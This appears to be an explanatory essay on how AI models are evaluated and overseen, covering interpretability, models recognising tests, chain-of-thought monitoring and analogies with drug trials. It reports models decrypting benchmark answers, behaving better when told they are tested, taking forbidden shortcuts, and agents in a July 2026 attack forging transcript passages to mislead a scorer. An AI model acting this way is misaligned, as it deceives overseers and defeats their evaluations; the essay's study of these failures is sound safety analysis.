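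Someone who can read assembly language knows what each instruction does, but may not see that fifty of them together calculate a late-payment penalty. Understanding a model's individual neurons is progress of the same limited kind. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes an early paper that compared interpretability research to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Unlike a compiled program, however, a model never had source code. testingthewaters also points out that outsiders can't tell whether Goodfire's techniques work on commercial models whose designs are secret.

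The large laboratories have lowered their aims. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could make measurable progress. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cited Anthropic's study of whether Claude recognised when it was being tested, in which a simple comparison of the model's internal activity worked and more ambitious methods did not help.

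A year later, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced a similar change at Anthropic. The team had long aimed to understand a model's mechanisms completely. It now focuses on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching bad behaviour that doesn't appear in a model's written reasoning and tracing where it came from. Lindsey and Cammarata disagree less than they appear to, because most of a model's parts may be readable even while researchers still can't fully explain the whole.

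One of the newer tools translates a model's internal activity into English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how it works:

1. They record the list of numbers inside the model at some point in its work.
2. A copy of the model, the verbaliser, turns the numbers into a text description.
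3. A second copy, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to rebuild the numbers.
4. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals.

If the description leaves out something important, the reconstructor should do badly. But training rewards accurate numbers and does not directly require the text to be true or even readable. The researchers therefore checked their main findings by other methods. Anthropic now bases some of its monitors on such tools, though Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

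### Tests that a model can recognise

An AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone having intended it. Ordinary software does so only if somebody programs it to, as Volkswagen's engineers did when they wrote software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only then. RBS and TSB tested their software poorly, but it did not respond to being tested. RBS used unrepresentative data for its upgrade, and TSB tested one data centre instead of two.

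Models can also defeat a test by identifying it. BrowseComp measures how well a model finds obscure facts on the web. According to Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026), the model sometimes recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers, so in those cases its score was a poor measure of its ability to search. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost never noticing tests to noticing them nearly as often as American models within months.

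Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real work. The tests concerned long tasks in which an agent runs into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when they recognised a test.

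Telling a model only that it was in a test did not significantly change the results, but telling it the test's purpose did, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong. The gap between tests and real work was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. A test can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is.

In an outside experiment, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 showed the more worrying pattern of behaving better when told that it was being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a task that tempts a model to take a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut 34% of the time, but only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%.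 The result is tentative because peralice tested only one task, did the work in a couple of days and deliberately chose the most revealing prompt change from an earlier study.

Anthropic's figures for a related model, Mythos 5.2, leave the same question open. The company's investigators used interpretability tools to look for signs that the model was treating an audit as a test. In 43% of transcripts, they found such signs connected to a particular choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, criticizes Anthropic for saying almost nothing about whether treating the audit as a test made those choices better or worse. The criticism seems fair, because the audit would overstate the model's safety if test awareness made it behave much better, and the 43% rate alone doesn't show whether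 it did.

Laboratories have several ways to reduce their dependence on tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) adds monitoring during training and real use, simulated deployments, and audits in which people or AI systems try to provoke bad behaviour. In *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, Cam (2026) proposes removing descriptions of particular tests from training text, but admits that the case rests heavily on intuition. Removing them might be harder when agents write the tests, because the agents' notes and code could easily end up in later training data.

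### Asking a model for its reasons

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Banks had nothing comparable for their old software. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) thought developers should check this reasoning for signs of intended misbehaviour, but warned that such checks miss some misbehaviour and might not remain possible.

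The attack that OpenAI's agents carried out in July 2026 is evidence both for and against relying on monitoring of AI reasoning. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its current system for monitoring reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That system was not running at the time. Investigators from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI, working mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written.

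The agents had looked into ways of altering those transcripts because they expected a scorer to read them. METR found small falsified passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts it checked and couldn't rule out having missed better forgeries. Old logs are often incomplete or wrong, but the software that wrote them did not try to mislead the reader.

Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better initial training made models better at solving problems without writing anything down. It also found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase their control over what their reasoning shows. Both abilities make monitoring harder, and AI-designed AI depends heavily on text from other models.

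The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, also found that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, UK AISI, 2026). According to its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

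An engineer can also ask a model afterwards why it did something. In a new session, the model has to infer the reason from the logs, as a newly hired programmer would. Even in the original session, its answer may not describe what happened inside the model. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Interpretability Research Team* records that in October 2025 Anthropic found a "limited but functional" ability in its models to report on their own internal states. This makes asking worthwhile, but the answers still need to be checked.

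Rerunning the decision is a better check, and one that nobody could perform on the programmer who wrote a rounding rule in 1974. Suppose an agent dropped a class of contracts from the training data and gave as its reason that a small trial model had scored better without them. Engineers could give the same agent the same files 100 times with the score visible and 100 times with it hidden. If it drops the contracts 90 times when the score is visible and 20 times when it is hidden, the score evidently mattered. If it drops them 90 times in both cases, the stated reason was probably not the real one.

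The experiment requires the agent, its inputs and its tools, so a laboratory has to decide in advance to keep them. Engineers could in principle rerun the main model in the July incident indefinitely, but it became unavailable before the investigation ended. METR could not query it, and OpenAI told METR that OpenAI's own researchers couldn't either.

### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

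People have often relied on things they couldn't explain. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but John Vane didn't show how it reduces pain and inflammation until 1971. Surgeons used ether from the 1840s without knowing how it made patients unconscious. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines by 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot worked out the theory of such engines. A rule against using things nobody can explain would have kept all three out of use, which would have done great harm. So the lack of an explanation for a model's weights doesn't by itself show that using the model is reckless.

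Trials helped make medicines reasonably safe even when nobody could explain how they worked. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers a particular harm, the true rate is probably below one in 1,000, because at that rate there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no cases (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). No drug company could afford a trial of three million patients, but an AI laboratory can run a model on a task three million times and, if nothing goes wrong, conclude that the failure rate is probably below about one in a million.

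The calculation works only if the trial resembles later use. A pill has the same effect in or out of a trial, but Fable 5.2 cheated about a fifth as often when given one extra sentence. Trials can also leave out the people who will be harmed. Thalidomide's makers sold it in West Germany from 1957 as a safe sedative, and it injured some 10,000 unborn children worldwide before they withdrew it there in 1961. Medicine's good record owes a lot to the stricter rules that governments adopted afterwards.

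Engineers could also protect themselves with a margin of safety. Builders who didn't fully understand their materials could make everything thicker than seemed necessary, because a bridge that has carried a 20-tonne lorry will almost certainly carry a 10-tonne one. This works for things that respond smoothly to a change in load, which neither software nor model weights do reliably. NATS's system, for example, handled enormous numbers of flight plans and then stopped at one no bigger than the others.

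Aspirin is the same substance it was in 1899, so more than a century of experience applies to the next tablet. Any one AI model is at least as stable, because its saved weights don't change. Companies could in principle keep a model in service for ten years and build up a similar record, but they replace it because the next one is more capable, and only some of what they learned about the old model applies to the new one. A laboratory might still keep an older, well-studied model for a job such as checking data, though it would probably miss some faults that a newer one could find.

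Bad reactions to medicines are mostly independent of one another. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000 and a million people take it, about 100 will be seriously harmed, and doctors may notice after the first dozen. But copies of an AI model tend to miss the same things, so 10,000 copies reviewing code may all overlook the same kind of flaw and report nothing unusual.

AI models can also help design their replacements, which medicines and engines never did. A patient's bad reaction to aspirin has no effect on next year's tablets. But when a model chooses training data for its successor, a flaw that nobody noticed in the first model can become part of the second, which may then check the third.
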